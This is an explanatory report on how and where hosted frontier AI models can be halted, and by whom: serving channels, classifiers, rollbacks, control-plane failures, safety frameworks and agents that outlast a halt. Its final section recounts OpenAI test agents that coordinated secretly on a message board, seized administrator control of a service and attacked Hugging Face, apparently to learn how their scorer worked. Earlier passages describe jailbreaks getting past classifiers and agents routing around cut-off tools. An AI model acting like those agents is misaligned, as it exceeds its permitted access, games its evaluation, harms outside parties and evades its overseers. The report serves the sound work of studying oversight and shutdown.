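# Where a hosted frontier AI model can be halted, and who controls each point

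## How a hosted model reaches its users, and what a halt can cover

A hosted AI model runs on computers that its users neither own nor control, and they reach it over a network. Most frontier models, the most capable systems on the market at a given time, reach the public this way, including OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. Hosting means that someone other than the user can turn the model off. A chain of several companies often connects the developer to the user, so how much use stops, and how soon, depends on who acts and where. A halting point is a place in that chain where a party can stop some or all use of a model.

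A halt needs a technical means of stopping the model, someone with the authority to order it, and someone who knows that it is necessary. One party need not have all three. A cloud company may be able to cut power to a machine without knowing that someone is misusing the model running on it. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, draws a similar distinction and argues that the phrase "kill switch" hides it by making the whole problem sound like an engineering one.

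### One request, from application to chip and back

Suppose an insurance company's claims software uses Claude to summarize an accident report. The software sends a message containing the report, the model's name and a credential to an endpoint, the network address that receives requests for a model. The insurer controls everything up to this point, so its engineers can delete the credential or name a different model without anyone's permission.

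Whoever runs the endpoint decides whether messages arrive. The blogger Simon Willison quoted Amazon's account of a 2025 failure in which an automated clean-up removed every internet address for one regional endpoint of a database service. Software that looks up an endpoint with no addresses finds nothing to connect to, even if the machines behind it are working.

The request next reaches a gateway, which checks the credential and the customer's permissions. Two companies can share this step. *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic's guide to buying Claude through Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes one such arrangement. AWS authenticates the customer, then issues a signed token and forwards it to Anthropic, which sets the customer's usage limits. Either company could refuse the insurer's request.

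Routing software then chooses a group of servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company keeps separate server pools for short and very long inputs, and its routing is "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tend to go to the server that answered before.

Those servers store the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Running it to answer a request is called inference. The chips use the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), select one, add it to the text and repeat until the answer is complete. Claude models are too large for a single chip, so Anthropic spreads each over tens of chips or more. It uses Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The completed answer travels back to the insurer, often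 through filters that can block it. The whole chain from endpoint to model and back is called the serving stack.

Operators start, stop and configure the machines through separate software called the control plane. Google Cloud advertises that its platform handles capacity, load balancing and failover for Claude. Failover is the automatic transfer of work from a failed machine, site or model to another. If somebody unplugs one server to halt the model, an automated system like this may treat the loss as a fault and move the work elsewhere. An operator who wants the model to stay off has to change the control plane's instructions.

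### Channels

The insurer could have reached the same model by several routes, or channels, and they differ mainly in who runs the inference.

Anthropic's own service, made up of its applications and its direct programming interface (API), is the simplest route to users. Anthropic operates the stack from the endpoint onward, although cloud companies may own the hardware.

In a cloud catalogue, the host (the cloud company) runs the model itself. The clearest case is Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns a separate account for each model provider in each region, and copies the provider's inference software into it after the model is delivered. The provider has no access to that account. On this description, Anthropic cannot log in to stop Claude on Bedrock, and someone at AWS has to do it. Google runs a similar catalogue, where it sets both the quotas and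 the dates on which old models retire, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. The technology news site InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft also runs inference for the OpenAI models it sells on Azure, its cloud.

A marketplace listing can look much like a catalogue model to the buyer, who signs in through a cloud account and pays on the cloud bill, but the developer runs the inference. Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Foundry, Microsoft's AI catalogue, are both sold this way. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a choice between Azure's machines and Anthropic's own, with Anthropic operating the service on both. In Foundry, the Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable class, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Since Amazon sells Claude both ways, and Google now has an Anthropic-managed offering too, customers can't tell from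 the bill alone who can switch the model off.

A distributor adds another layer by offering a model inside its own product or gateway without running the model itself. GitHub, a software-hosting company owned by Microsoft, does this with Claude in its coding assistant, Copilot. It lists AWS, Anthropic and Google Cloud as hosts for Copilot's Claude models and runs inputs and outputs through its own content filters. If one host stops serving Claude, GitHub may still have the other two. Copilot also includes Kimi K2.7 Code, whose developer, Moonshot AI, has published the weights. GitHub and Microsoft manage the machines that run it and send no prompts to Moonshot, so Moonshot can't halt the model in Copilot by closing a service of its own.

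The last channel is the private installation, where the customer holds the machines and often the weights. Poolside, which sells AI models for programming, lets customers run them in their own GPU workloads. A government agency can do the same on a closed network, and a halt then depends on the agency's own staff. Government customers don't always use private installations. For example, Anthropic directs customers who need certain US government security authorizations to Bedrock, which AWS operates.

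### From one request to every model

The scope of a halt is what it covers, which can range from a single answer to every model a company serves. A wider scope stops more misuse but also cuts off more people who have done nothing wrong.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, compiled what was probably the first systematic list of such measures for models already in use. ("Probably", because their table draws heavily on an earlier appendix by Shevlane and colleagues.) It is a proposal from September 2023, by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and should not be mistaken for an inventory of what companies had built. They sort the measures into five classes:

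- restrictions on users, such as blocklists of offenders or allowlists of trusted customers;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities or features, including output filters and shorter context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once);
- restrictions on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications;
- shutdown, which covers removal from the market, cutting power to the relevant part of a data center, destroying the model, and a moratorium on its return until an independent review approves it.

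Arranged by scope instead, with some rungs that their list lacks, the possibilities form a ladder.

| Scope | What stops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One request | A single answer | A filter blocks output that resembles malware |
| One user or organization | All use by that customer | The operator blocks an account |
| One feature | One ability, for everyone or for some | The developer turns off web browsing or fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data) |
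| One channel | Use through one route | A host removes the model from its catalogue |
| One country | Use from that territory | OpenAI's past geoblocking of Italy |
| One model | Use of that model through every channel | Full removal from the market |
| All models | Everything the company serves | The developer closes its whole service |

A single halt can combine several limits. For example, a developer might close one feature of one model in one country. Customers can also halt a model for their own users. GitHub explains that the owner of an organization's Copilot account can disable a model for its members. Rate limits are hard to class as halts because they slow use without ending it.

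Halting a model for only some users requires a way to tell them apart from everyone else. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Attackers can also get around a narrow halt. In a hypothetical scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers exempting trusted customers from a shutdown but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts.

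A wide halt can also do harm, and the harm grows as more products come to depend on the model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products could depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be more hesitant to halt a model once it is built into software used by hospitals or utilities. They recommend agreeing on fallbacks with such customers in advance, such as an older model or a human operator. Their proposals assume that the developer or another upstream party still controls access, and they consider most of these restrictions unenforceable for models with published weights.

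### Where the time goes

The time to halt has five parts: detecting that something is wrong, tracing it to a source, deciding what to do, executing the decision, and spreading the halt to the remaining channels. Execution time here means the time from the decision until requests fail. Each channel has its own execution time, so a halt may be complete on the developer's service hours before it is complete on other channels.

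Who can detect misuse depends on who can see the traffic. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS retains prompts and answers for some Bedrock models to look for abuse and does not share them with the model's developer. Fable 5 began under a different arrangement. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was temporarily retaining data from Bedrock customers to detect misuse. The security researcher Chris Farris objected that this destroyed Bedrock's value as neutral ground between customers and model providers. His concern is reasonable for a hospital or a bank, but a developer that cannot see any of a channel's traffic must depend on others to tell it when to halt the model there.

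An attack can be detected well before anyone traces it to its source. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez recounts that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents at their source, and for those four days OpenAI had not connected them to the attack.

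A halt can be triggered automatically or by a person. O'Brien and colleagues favor automatic triggers where harm could occur before people had time to meet, as when a filter catches instructions for a new pathogen, and human judgment where no one foresaw the problem. They also cite Toyota's production line, where any worker may pull a cord to stop work, as an example of how to share the power to halt.

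Anthropic's 2025 postmortem gives dates for nearly every step of a repair, though not of a halt. On August 5, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Users complained early that month, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from ordinary complaints, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Around then, a routine load-balancing change made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4 and finished by September 16 on its own platform and Google's Vertex AI, and by September 18 on Bedrock. An emergency stop should be faster, since it doesn't require proof that answers are good again, but in this case detection and tracing took most of the first month, and the rollout across channels took two more weeks.

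An invented example shows how much a slow channel can matter. Suppose a model receives 1 million requests an hour and someone orders a complete halt. The developer's own service carries 60% of the traffic and stops after one hour. A cloud catalogue carries 30% and stops after four hours, and private installations carry 10% and stop after eight. The number of requests served after the order is each channel's hourly traffic multiplied by its delay:

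(600,000 × 1) + (300,000 × 4) + (100,000 × 8) = 2,600,000

The catalogue and the private installations account for 2 million of these requests, about 77%, although they carry only 40% of normal traffic. Stopping the developer's own service instantly would prevent 600,000 requests, while cutting the time it takes to stop the catalogue from four hours to one would prevent 900,000.

Customers may switch platforms when one closes, which the sum does not account for. Anthropic tells customers that they can run work on more than one platform and fail over between them. If a quarter of the traffic on the developer's service moves to the catalogue when that service closes, 150,000 requests an hour continue for three more hours, and the total rises to 3.05 million.

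### Suspension, withdrawal and deletion

Suspending access makes requests fail but leaves the weights in place. Anyone who can suspend access this way can also restore it, as Anthropic had done worldwide for Fable 5 by July 1, less than three weeks after the June suspension.

Withdrawing a model version is meant to last. Developers do it routinely when they retire old models, and the date can depend on the channel. Foundry follows Anthropic's retirement schedule, while Google sets its own for the catalogue it manages, so a version can be withdrawn from one and still be sold through the other. A developer that has kept the weights can restore a withdrawn version, but by then its customers may have rewritten their software to use a replacement.

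Deleting the last copy of the weights is irreversible, because retraining on the same data would be very expensive and would not ordinarily produce the same weights. Deletion also deprives investigators of the model they would need to examine. If the developer deletes its copies but a host, a private customer or a thief still has one, the developer can no longer run the model, but whoever has the remaining copy can.

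## The developer's serving stack

On its own service, the developer runs everything from the endpoint to the model, so it has more ways to halt a model than any other party. These range from blocking one answer to shutting down every model it serves. The narrow controls act automatically on ordinary traffic all day. Developers seldom use the wide ones, and most public evidence about them comes from repairs and accidents, which are an imperfect guide to how fast a deliberate halt would be.

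### Blocking a request

The narrowest control is a classifier, a model that estimates how likely text is to fall into a forbidden category, such as instructions for making a weapon. It is usually much smaller than the main model. The developer's safety staff choose the categories and set a threshold. When an estimate exceeds the threshold, software automatically refuses the request or cuts off the answer. A classifier that runs before the main model can check only the request, while one that runs after it can also check the answer. But if the service sends text to the user as the model produces it, the user may read the first lines before the classifier stops the answer.

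The threshold is a compromise because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 1 million requests an hour, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. Each hour, it blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so roughly 98% of the blocked requests are harmless. Raising the threshold blocks far fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through.

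Everything the classifier doesn't block keeps running. The model answers the five harmful requests that slipped through, and the users behind the other 95 keep their accounts and can try a new wording. Attackers look for a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably gets past the safeguards, and it will probably keep working until the developer retrains the classifier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. Anthropic backs them with attack testing and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. Some trusted users are exempt from the classifiers, so Anthropic needs a different control if one of them turns out to be malicious or someone steals their account.

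A repaired classifier can also make a wider halt unnecessary. According to Perez, Anthropic restored Fable 5 after training a classifier to block the bypass the government had cited in ordering the suspension.

### Revoking a key or closing an account

An API key is the credential that a customer's software sends with every request. The developer's staff or an automated abuse system can revoke a key by marking it invalid in the records that the gateway checks. Later requests with that key fail, while the model keeps serving everyone else. Customers can usually revoke their own keys too, and normally do so when a key is stolen.

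Revoking a key doesn't always cut off access immediately. A gateway normally checks a key when a request arrives, so an answer already in progress will usually finish. Some gateways cache key records to save time, and a revoked key then works until the cached copy expires. A revoked signed token also works until it expires if the gateway checks only its signature and expiry time. These delays may be short, but a program can send many requests in a few minutes.

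Closing an account invalidates all its keys, but the person behind it may open another account or reach the same model through another channel. A distributor's key can serve thousands of people, and revoking it cuts off all of the distributor's users. The developer can single out one of them only if the distributor passes along some identifier.

The developer also has to know which account to close. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose model helps unknown attackers destabilize a small country's government and steal trade secrets about computer chips. Because the company doesn't yet know who is responsible, it lowers the hourly prompt limit for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. Identifying the attackers takes several months, and until then the lower limit restricts ordinary customers as well as the attackers.

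### Switching off a feature

Developers often put optional functions, such as web browsing or running code, behind feature flags. A feature flag is a setting that the service reads while it runs, so an engineer can turn a function off without installing new software. Operators can usually limit a flag to some users. If a function is faulty, they can disable it without withdrawing the model, which stays available for ordinary conversation.

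How much the flag stops depends on whose machines run the tool. If the developer's servers run the web searches, turning off the flag stops them for everyone it covers. But often the model only produces a structured message that names a function and the values to use, and the customer's software runs the function. The developer can stop its model from producing these messages, but the function still works and the customer can connect it to another company's model. Perez notes that even when somebody cuts off a tool, an agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks in several steps) may retry, substitute another tool or find a different route.

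Perez reports that Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* of 2022, an internal rulebook for its products, requires developers to describe how they would turn features off and roll a system back, including how long each step takes to reach all endpoints. Outsiders can rarely find this execution time for any AI service.

### Rerouting to another model

Operators can send all requests for one model to another by changing which servers the model's name points to. They can also add a rule that diverts only some requests. In both cases the user still gets an answer, though it may be worse.

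Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, Perez explains, but in Fable 5 classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A false alarm does less harm when a request is diverted than when it is refused, since a student with a harmless chemistry question still gets help. The developer can therefore use a more sensitive classifier. The arrangement fails if the classifier misses a request on one of these subjects and the stronger model answers it, or if the weaker model is capable enough to do harm.

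Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 gives an idea of what a partial reroute leaves behind. It began by sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Before it was over, Anthropic found, about 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had sent at least one message that went astray. (The share of misrouted requests had risen by then.) People who send many requests have many chances to meet a rare fault. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong place, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is

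1 − 0.992^50 ≈ 0.33

If operators reroute nearly all traffic away from a dangerous model but 0.8% of requests still reach it, a user who tries 50 times has about a one-in-three chance of getting through, even though a dashboard would show the halt as more than 99% complete. With sticky routing, fewer users get through, but those who do may stay connected. To complete a reroute, operators have to move existing conversations as well as new ones.

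### Rolling back to an earlier version

In a rollback, the engineers who run the service replace the current version of a model, or of the software around it, with an earlier one. They can do this only if they have kept the earlier version and have machines to run it on. The faulty version stops, but users keep their service.

#### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company rolled back an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear to them that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with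 every conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The faulty version was fully in place for about three days before the rollback began, and the rollback took another day. If traffic moved back at an even rate, the faulty version handled as many requests that day as it would have in 12 hours of full use. OpenAI says it moved at this pace to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. To change versions, operators have to load different weights onto the machines, and if they do this everywhere at once, no machines are left to answer users.

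The 24 hours are better evidence of how a developer acts when it puts continuity ahead of speed than of how long OpenAI would need to make GPT-4o unavailable, because an emergency stop needs no replacement model. Changing the system prompt was faster because it altered only text. But it left the faulty weights running, and instructing a model is less reliable than removing it.

OpenAI had some warning before the release, because a few expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it went ahead. It later suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed to the problem. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers,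 so sycophancy could raise the approval figures that OpenAI was using to look for faults. A monitoring system based on user satisfaction would therefore be a poor trigger for halting a sycophantic model.

#### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's postmortem covers three faults in the software and hardware that served Claude. None came from the weights, so returning to an older Claude model would have been the wrong remedy. Engineers had to find and reverse particular changes to the serving stack, which they did on different dates depending on the fault, model and channel.

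| Fault | Where it occurred | Models affected | Introduced | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Vertex AI | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | New routing from September 4, complete on the last channel by September 18 |
| Stray characters and errors in answers | TPU servers for Anthropic's own API | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 | Change reversed on September 2 |
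| Wrong choice of the next token | TPU servers for Anthropic's own API | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | August 25–26 | Change reversed for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12; later also for Sonnet 4 |

Only the routing error reached the cloud hosts. Anthropic put the peak at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, compared with 0.18% on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A developer looking at only one of the hosts might have seen no reason to act. The two TPU faults affected only Anthropic's own service, where it could reverse the changes without waiting for anyone else.

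The token fault is the most instructive for rollback because "the last version that worked" was hard to define. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been masking a deeper fault in a fast but approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. That method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for some models and some batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that the chips handle together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

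Anthropic then reversed the change one model at a time. It confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 first and acted on Opus 3 eight days later, after noticing user complaints that fitted the pattern. Engineers could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too. For a safety problem, reversing a change without proof is the sensible default, because waiting for proof on each model leaves the others exposed. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

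A developer can announce a fix before it is in place on every channel. In *Model output quality* (2025), its running log of the incident, Anthropic announced on September 12 that it had deployed mitigations for every cause it had identified, and it marked the incident resolved on September 17. Yet the new routing was complete on Bedrock only by September 18. "Deployed" may have meant that the rollout had begun. In a halt, customers and regulators would need to know which channels the word covered.

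### Removing a model, or stopping all of them

If operators remove a model's name from the gateway, every request for that name fails. A developer would ordinarily retire an old model this way, and can do the same in an emergency. Services often let customers request the newest model in a family without giving a version, so operators have to remove or redirect those general names too. They also have to find every other name the same weights are offered under. Removing only Fable 5, for example, would have left the same model available as Mythos 5 to a smaller group of customers, with some safeguards lifted.

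A model removed from the public gateway may still run inside the company, because staff can have their own tools and route to the servers. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic warns that internal tools may have fewer restrictions than public products, and says that a developer with very advanced models should guard against misuse by its own most privileged employees. Copies that a cloud host runs are also outside the developer's gateway.

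To stop all inference, operators can close the gateway to every request or use the control plane to shut down the programs that run the models. Closing the gateway is easy to reverse because the models stay loaded, but anyone with an internal route can still use them. Shutting down the programs also stops internal use on those machines, but restoring service takes longer because the machines must load the weights again. Neither method undoes what a model has already started, and Perez points out that an agent's last instructions may still take effect after the model has stopped producing new ones.

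### When operators lose the control plane

The wide controls depend on the control plane, which can fail. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes how such a failure took down all the company's services on December 11, 2024. The case shows how a control can fail, but it is little evidence about OpenAI's present systems, because it is nearly two years old and OpenAI promised changes afterwards.

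OpenAI was running hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes. That afternoon its engineers installed a new monitoring service on all of them. The service made every machine send demanding queries to its cluster's control plane, which failed in the large clusters because thousands of machines were sending queries at once. Engineers had tried the service on a test cluster, but the fault appeared only in clusters above a certain size.

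The inference machines could in principle have kept running without the control plane, but they relied on it for the internal directory that translates service names into network addresses. Each machine kept a temporary copy of the addresses it had looked up, so everything seemed normal at first. As the copies expired over about 20 minutes, one service after another lost contact with the rest. By then the installation had spread to almost every cluster.

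OpenAI's engineers found the cause at 3:16 p.m., the minute at which customers first noticed trouble. They needed only to remove the monitoring service. But removing it required the control plane, and they could not get in. They tried three things in parallel:

- shrinking the clusters, to reduce the number of queries;
- blocking network access to the control plane, so that no new queries arrived;
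- adding capacity to the control plane, so that it could work through the backlog.

Together, these steps restored enough access to remove the service. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 p.m. and the last at 7:38 p.m., four hours and 22 minutes after the engineers knew what was wrong.

A team trying to halt a model could meet the same obstacle, knowing the problem and the fix but unable to apply it. In this outage, engineers lost access and the service failed together, so the models stopped reaching users anyway. That was an accident of the design, and OpenAI said it would change the design so that inference could survive longer without the control plane. The change makes sense for reliability, but in a future lockout the models might keep answering while nobody could send the machines a command to stop. OpenAI also promised engineers emergency access to the control plane under any circumstances,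 which therefore matters more for halting than the design change. A developer could also keep a way to close the gateway that does not depend on the control plane.

The 20 minutes of stale addresses show that an operator who halts a model by deleting its address may see requests succeed for a while afterwards and could wrongly conclude that the command had failed.

### Who inside the company may give the order

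Public documents are clearest about who decides at the top of the company. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment plans. If Anthropic wants to proceed despite high risk, largely because rival models pose similar dangers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on safety policy, must also approve. On paper, Anthropic does not need these extra approvals to withdraw a risky model.

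Classifiers act on standing rules, and a company that handles abuse at scale must let junior staff or software close accounts, so the chief executive need not approve each blocked request or revoked key. It is harder to say who can disable a feature or remove a whole model when that needs to happen in the middle of the night. OpenAI names no official who ordered the GPT-4o rollback, and it describes every decision, including the one to release the update, as the company's.

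O'Brien and colleagues suggest using a security operations center, as cybersecurity teams already do. The center is typically staffed day and night, watches for trouble, and follows plans written in advance. In their scenario about the attackers, the head of the center takes the matter to the chief information security officer and calls an emergency meeting, and the center then chooses the restriction. They also urge companies to decide beforehand who has authority over each step, and to write the possible restrictions into customer contracts. Without such terms, an engineer who fears a lawsuit or an outage at a hospital may hesitate to use a switch that takes seconds to operate.

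### Safety frameworks and models already running

Large developers publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risks. Perez examined those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and concluded that none treats the ability to interrupt a model as a design commitment or provides for halting one that is already running. The two commitments are separate, since a company could promise to withdraw a dangerous model without promising to build any particular switch.

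According to Perez, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides only for halting development. If a model reaches the highest risk level, "Critical", OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. For a model that pursues goals of its own, the framework relies on containment, which means running the model with restricted permissions so that it has few ways to do damage. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* considers the chance that someone will get around its safeguards. But Perez finds that its only response to an unacceptable remaining risk is to withhold deployment, and that it places this judgment before release.

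The companies' public promises are limited in these ways, but the companies have sometimes gone further in practice. OpenAI paused some of its work on advanced models in 2026. Earlier, within days of the framework's publication, it had rolled back GPT-4o for a fault that was not among the catastrophic risks the framework addresses. The main lesson it drew from the rollback was still about what to do before release. OpenAI said it would treat behavior and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and it planned a trial phase with volunteers.

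The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they cannot judge its systemic risks acceptable. Perez notes that each signatory makes that judgment itself, but the promise to withdraw or recall a model clearly covers models already in use.

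The text of Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, mostly supports Perez's claim. Its four main sections contain no procedure for taking a running model offline, no deadline for doing so, and no duty to maintain the means. But every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that explains, among other things, how it decided whether to continue deploying its models, so the review could at least lead to withdrawal. In an appendix about its competitors, the company also writes that it would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Pausing deployment could mean withdrawing a model from users, or only postponing the next release. Neither passage would help an engineer decide how to respond to a newly discovered severe jailbreak.

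Anthropic's policy was more explicit in version 2.2, from May 2025, which covered what the company would do if a model turned out to need stronger protections than it could supply at once. Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some responses or passing certain subjects to a less capable model, and would choose the least disruptive for customers among equally safe options. If those failed, it would "de-deploy the model", replace it with a weaker one, and restore the original only when the protections were ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures, and they had to share their plan with the board and the Trust.

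In the same version's clause on readiness, Anthropic promised to run exercises and to have internal procedures for several kinds of incident, including severe jailbreaks of deployed models. Those procedures were to cover restricting access in safety emergencies that it could not resolve otherwise. Perez's criticism would therefore have been wrong about the 2025 policy on the first count, halting a running model, and at least debatable on the second, since rehearsing access restrictions requires some means of imposing them.

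The list of governance commitments in version 3.4 has no readiness clause. Anthropic may well have kept the procedures in internal documents, but the current policy no longer commits the company to them. The policy's introduction justifies looser commitments in general by arguing that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the world may be no safer. This is a serious argument against long pauses in training or releasing models, but a much weaker one against emergency drills. A company can practice cutting off access to a model, and publish how long it took, without falling behind competitors.

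A worldwide suspension of Fable 5 had recently given Anthropic a reason to restore the clause. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, a week after the company finished bringing the model back.

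## Agents already at work when the halt comes

An agent is harder to halt than a chatbot because the model does only part of the work. An ordinary program called a loop does the rest, and it may run on the developer's machines or on a customer's. The loop sends the model a task, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the loop runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the loop reaches a limit on time, money or steps.

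If the developer closes the endpoint, the agent's next call to the model fails and the agent can't choose another action. But that call may not come for some time, and whatever the agent has already started continues.

Suppose the insurer's claims department runs such an agent, and the developer withdraws its model at 2 p.m. By then the agent has:

- emailed a repair shop to approve work on a car;
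- started a program that needs another 40 minutes to recalculate the company's reserves;
- scheduled a job that will pay the day's approved invoices at midnight;
- obtained, at 1 p.m., a token that gives 12 hours' access to the payment system.

The loop calls the model again at 2:40 and gets an error. The repair shop starts on the car anyway. At midnight the scheduled job pays the invoices, because it needs no model and the token is valid until 1 a.m. To prevent the payments, someone at the insurer has to delete the job, or the company that runs the payment system has to revoke the token. Neither will think to do this without knowing what the agent did that day, and the loop's record is the best place to find out. Anyone shutting the agent down in a hurry should therefore save the record first.

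A halt can also leave work half done. If the agent has deleted a claim from an old database but not yet entered it in the new one, the claim is in neither. The EU's AI Act requires that a stop button or similar procedure bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez complains that such requirements rarely define a safe state. After an agent is halted, a person or another model may have to take several more actions to reach one.

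Agent loops commonly retry failed calls because most failures are brief. If the developer restores the model the next morning, an agent may resume the previous day's task with an outdated record. An operator who wants the agent to stay stopped has to end its loop.

### Falling back to another model

Many operators give the loop a list of substitute models. When the first model fails, including when its developer has halted it, the loop sends the same record to the next model on the list, and the agent continues from the same step with the same tools and credentials.

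How much this matters depends on the reason for the halt. If the developer withdrew a model because it tended to delete files, the substitute may not have that fault, but it starts from a record that includes the first model's plans and may follow them. If a criminal set the task, the substitute will continue it unless its own safeguards stop it. A weaker substitute may also make mistakes after taking over work that the operator would have trusted only to the stronger model.

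A developer can cause the same switch by rerouting requests. Under Fable 5's arrangement, for example, classifiers diverted requests on certain subjects to another model. Because an agent makes a separate request at each step, one long task could pass back and forth between two models under such an arrangement. Operators can set the agent's loop to stop when a model has been withdrawn and to fall back to another only when the model has broken down. This works only if the gateway returns a different error in each case.

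### Stopping an agent without touching the model

Four other parties can interrupt an agent, whatever model it uses. One company may fill several of these roles.

| Party | What it can stop | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the loop | Every further step, on any model | Jobs running on other machines; messages already sent |
| Issuer of the agent's credentials | Any action that needs those credentials, including scheduled jobs | Actions that need no credentials, or that use others the agent has collected |
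| Owner of the network it runs in | Traffic to outside systems, including calls to a hosted model | Programs the agent has started outside the network |
| Owner of the system it acts on | The agent's actions on that system | The agent itself, which can turn to another system |

The operator of the loop is usually best placed to stop an agent already at work, because it can keep the agent from making further decisions and has the record of what the agent did. The owner of an affected system can act without knowing whose agent it is, but can protect only itself.

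Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. They found that no one had stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for agentic systems and legal authority for economic and informational harms. The 80% probably overstates how rarely people stop AI systems, because a collection of harms omits cases in which someone acted in time. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the means to stop an agent at every site where that is possible. In the best-documented case so far, though, the operator already had the means but didn't realize that it needed them.

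### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of what happened, written for the evaluation organization METR with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. An internal research model, never intended for release, was responsible for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took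 part.

#### Early warnings

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an alert on June 27, two weeks before the attack. Responders traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On July 4, the agents' heavy use brought that service down. The next day OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and revoked their credentials. It rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. On July 8, agents created a new message board. According to OpenAI, they came from a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed. If the model learned the habit there, wiping the board did not remove it from the model's weights.

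The people who saw the warnings also could not interpret them. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a UN scientific panel dates the first missed sign to May, when engineers noticed unauthorized traffic but understood its wider meaning only after an audit in July.

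#### Hugging Face ends the attack

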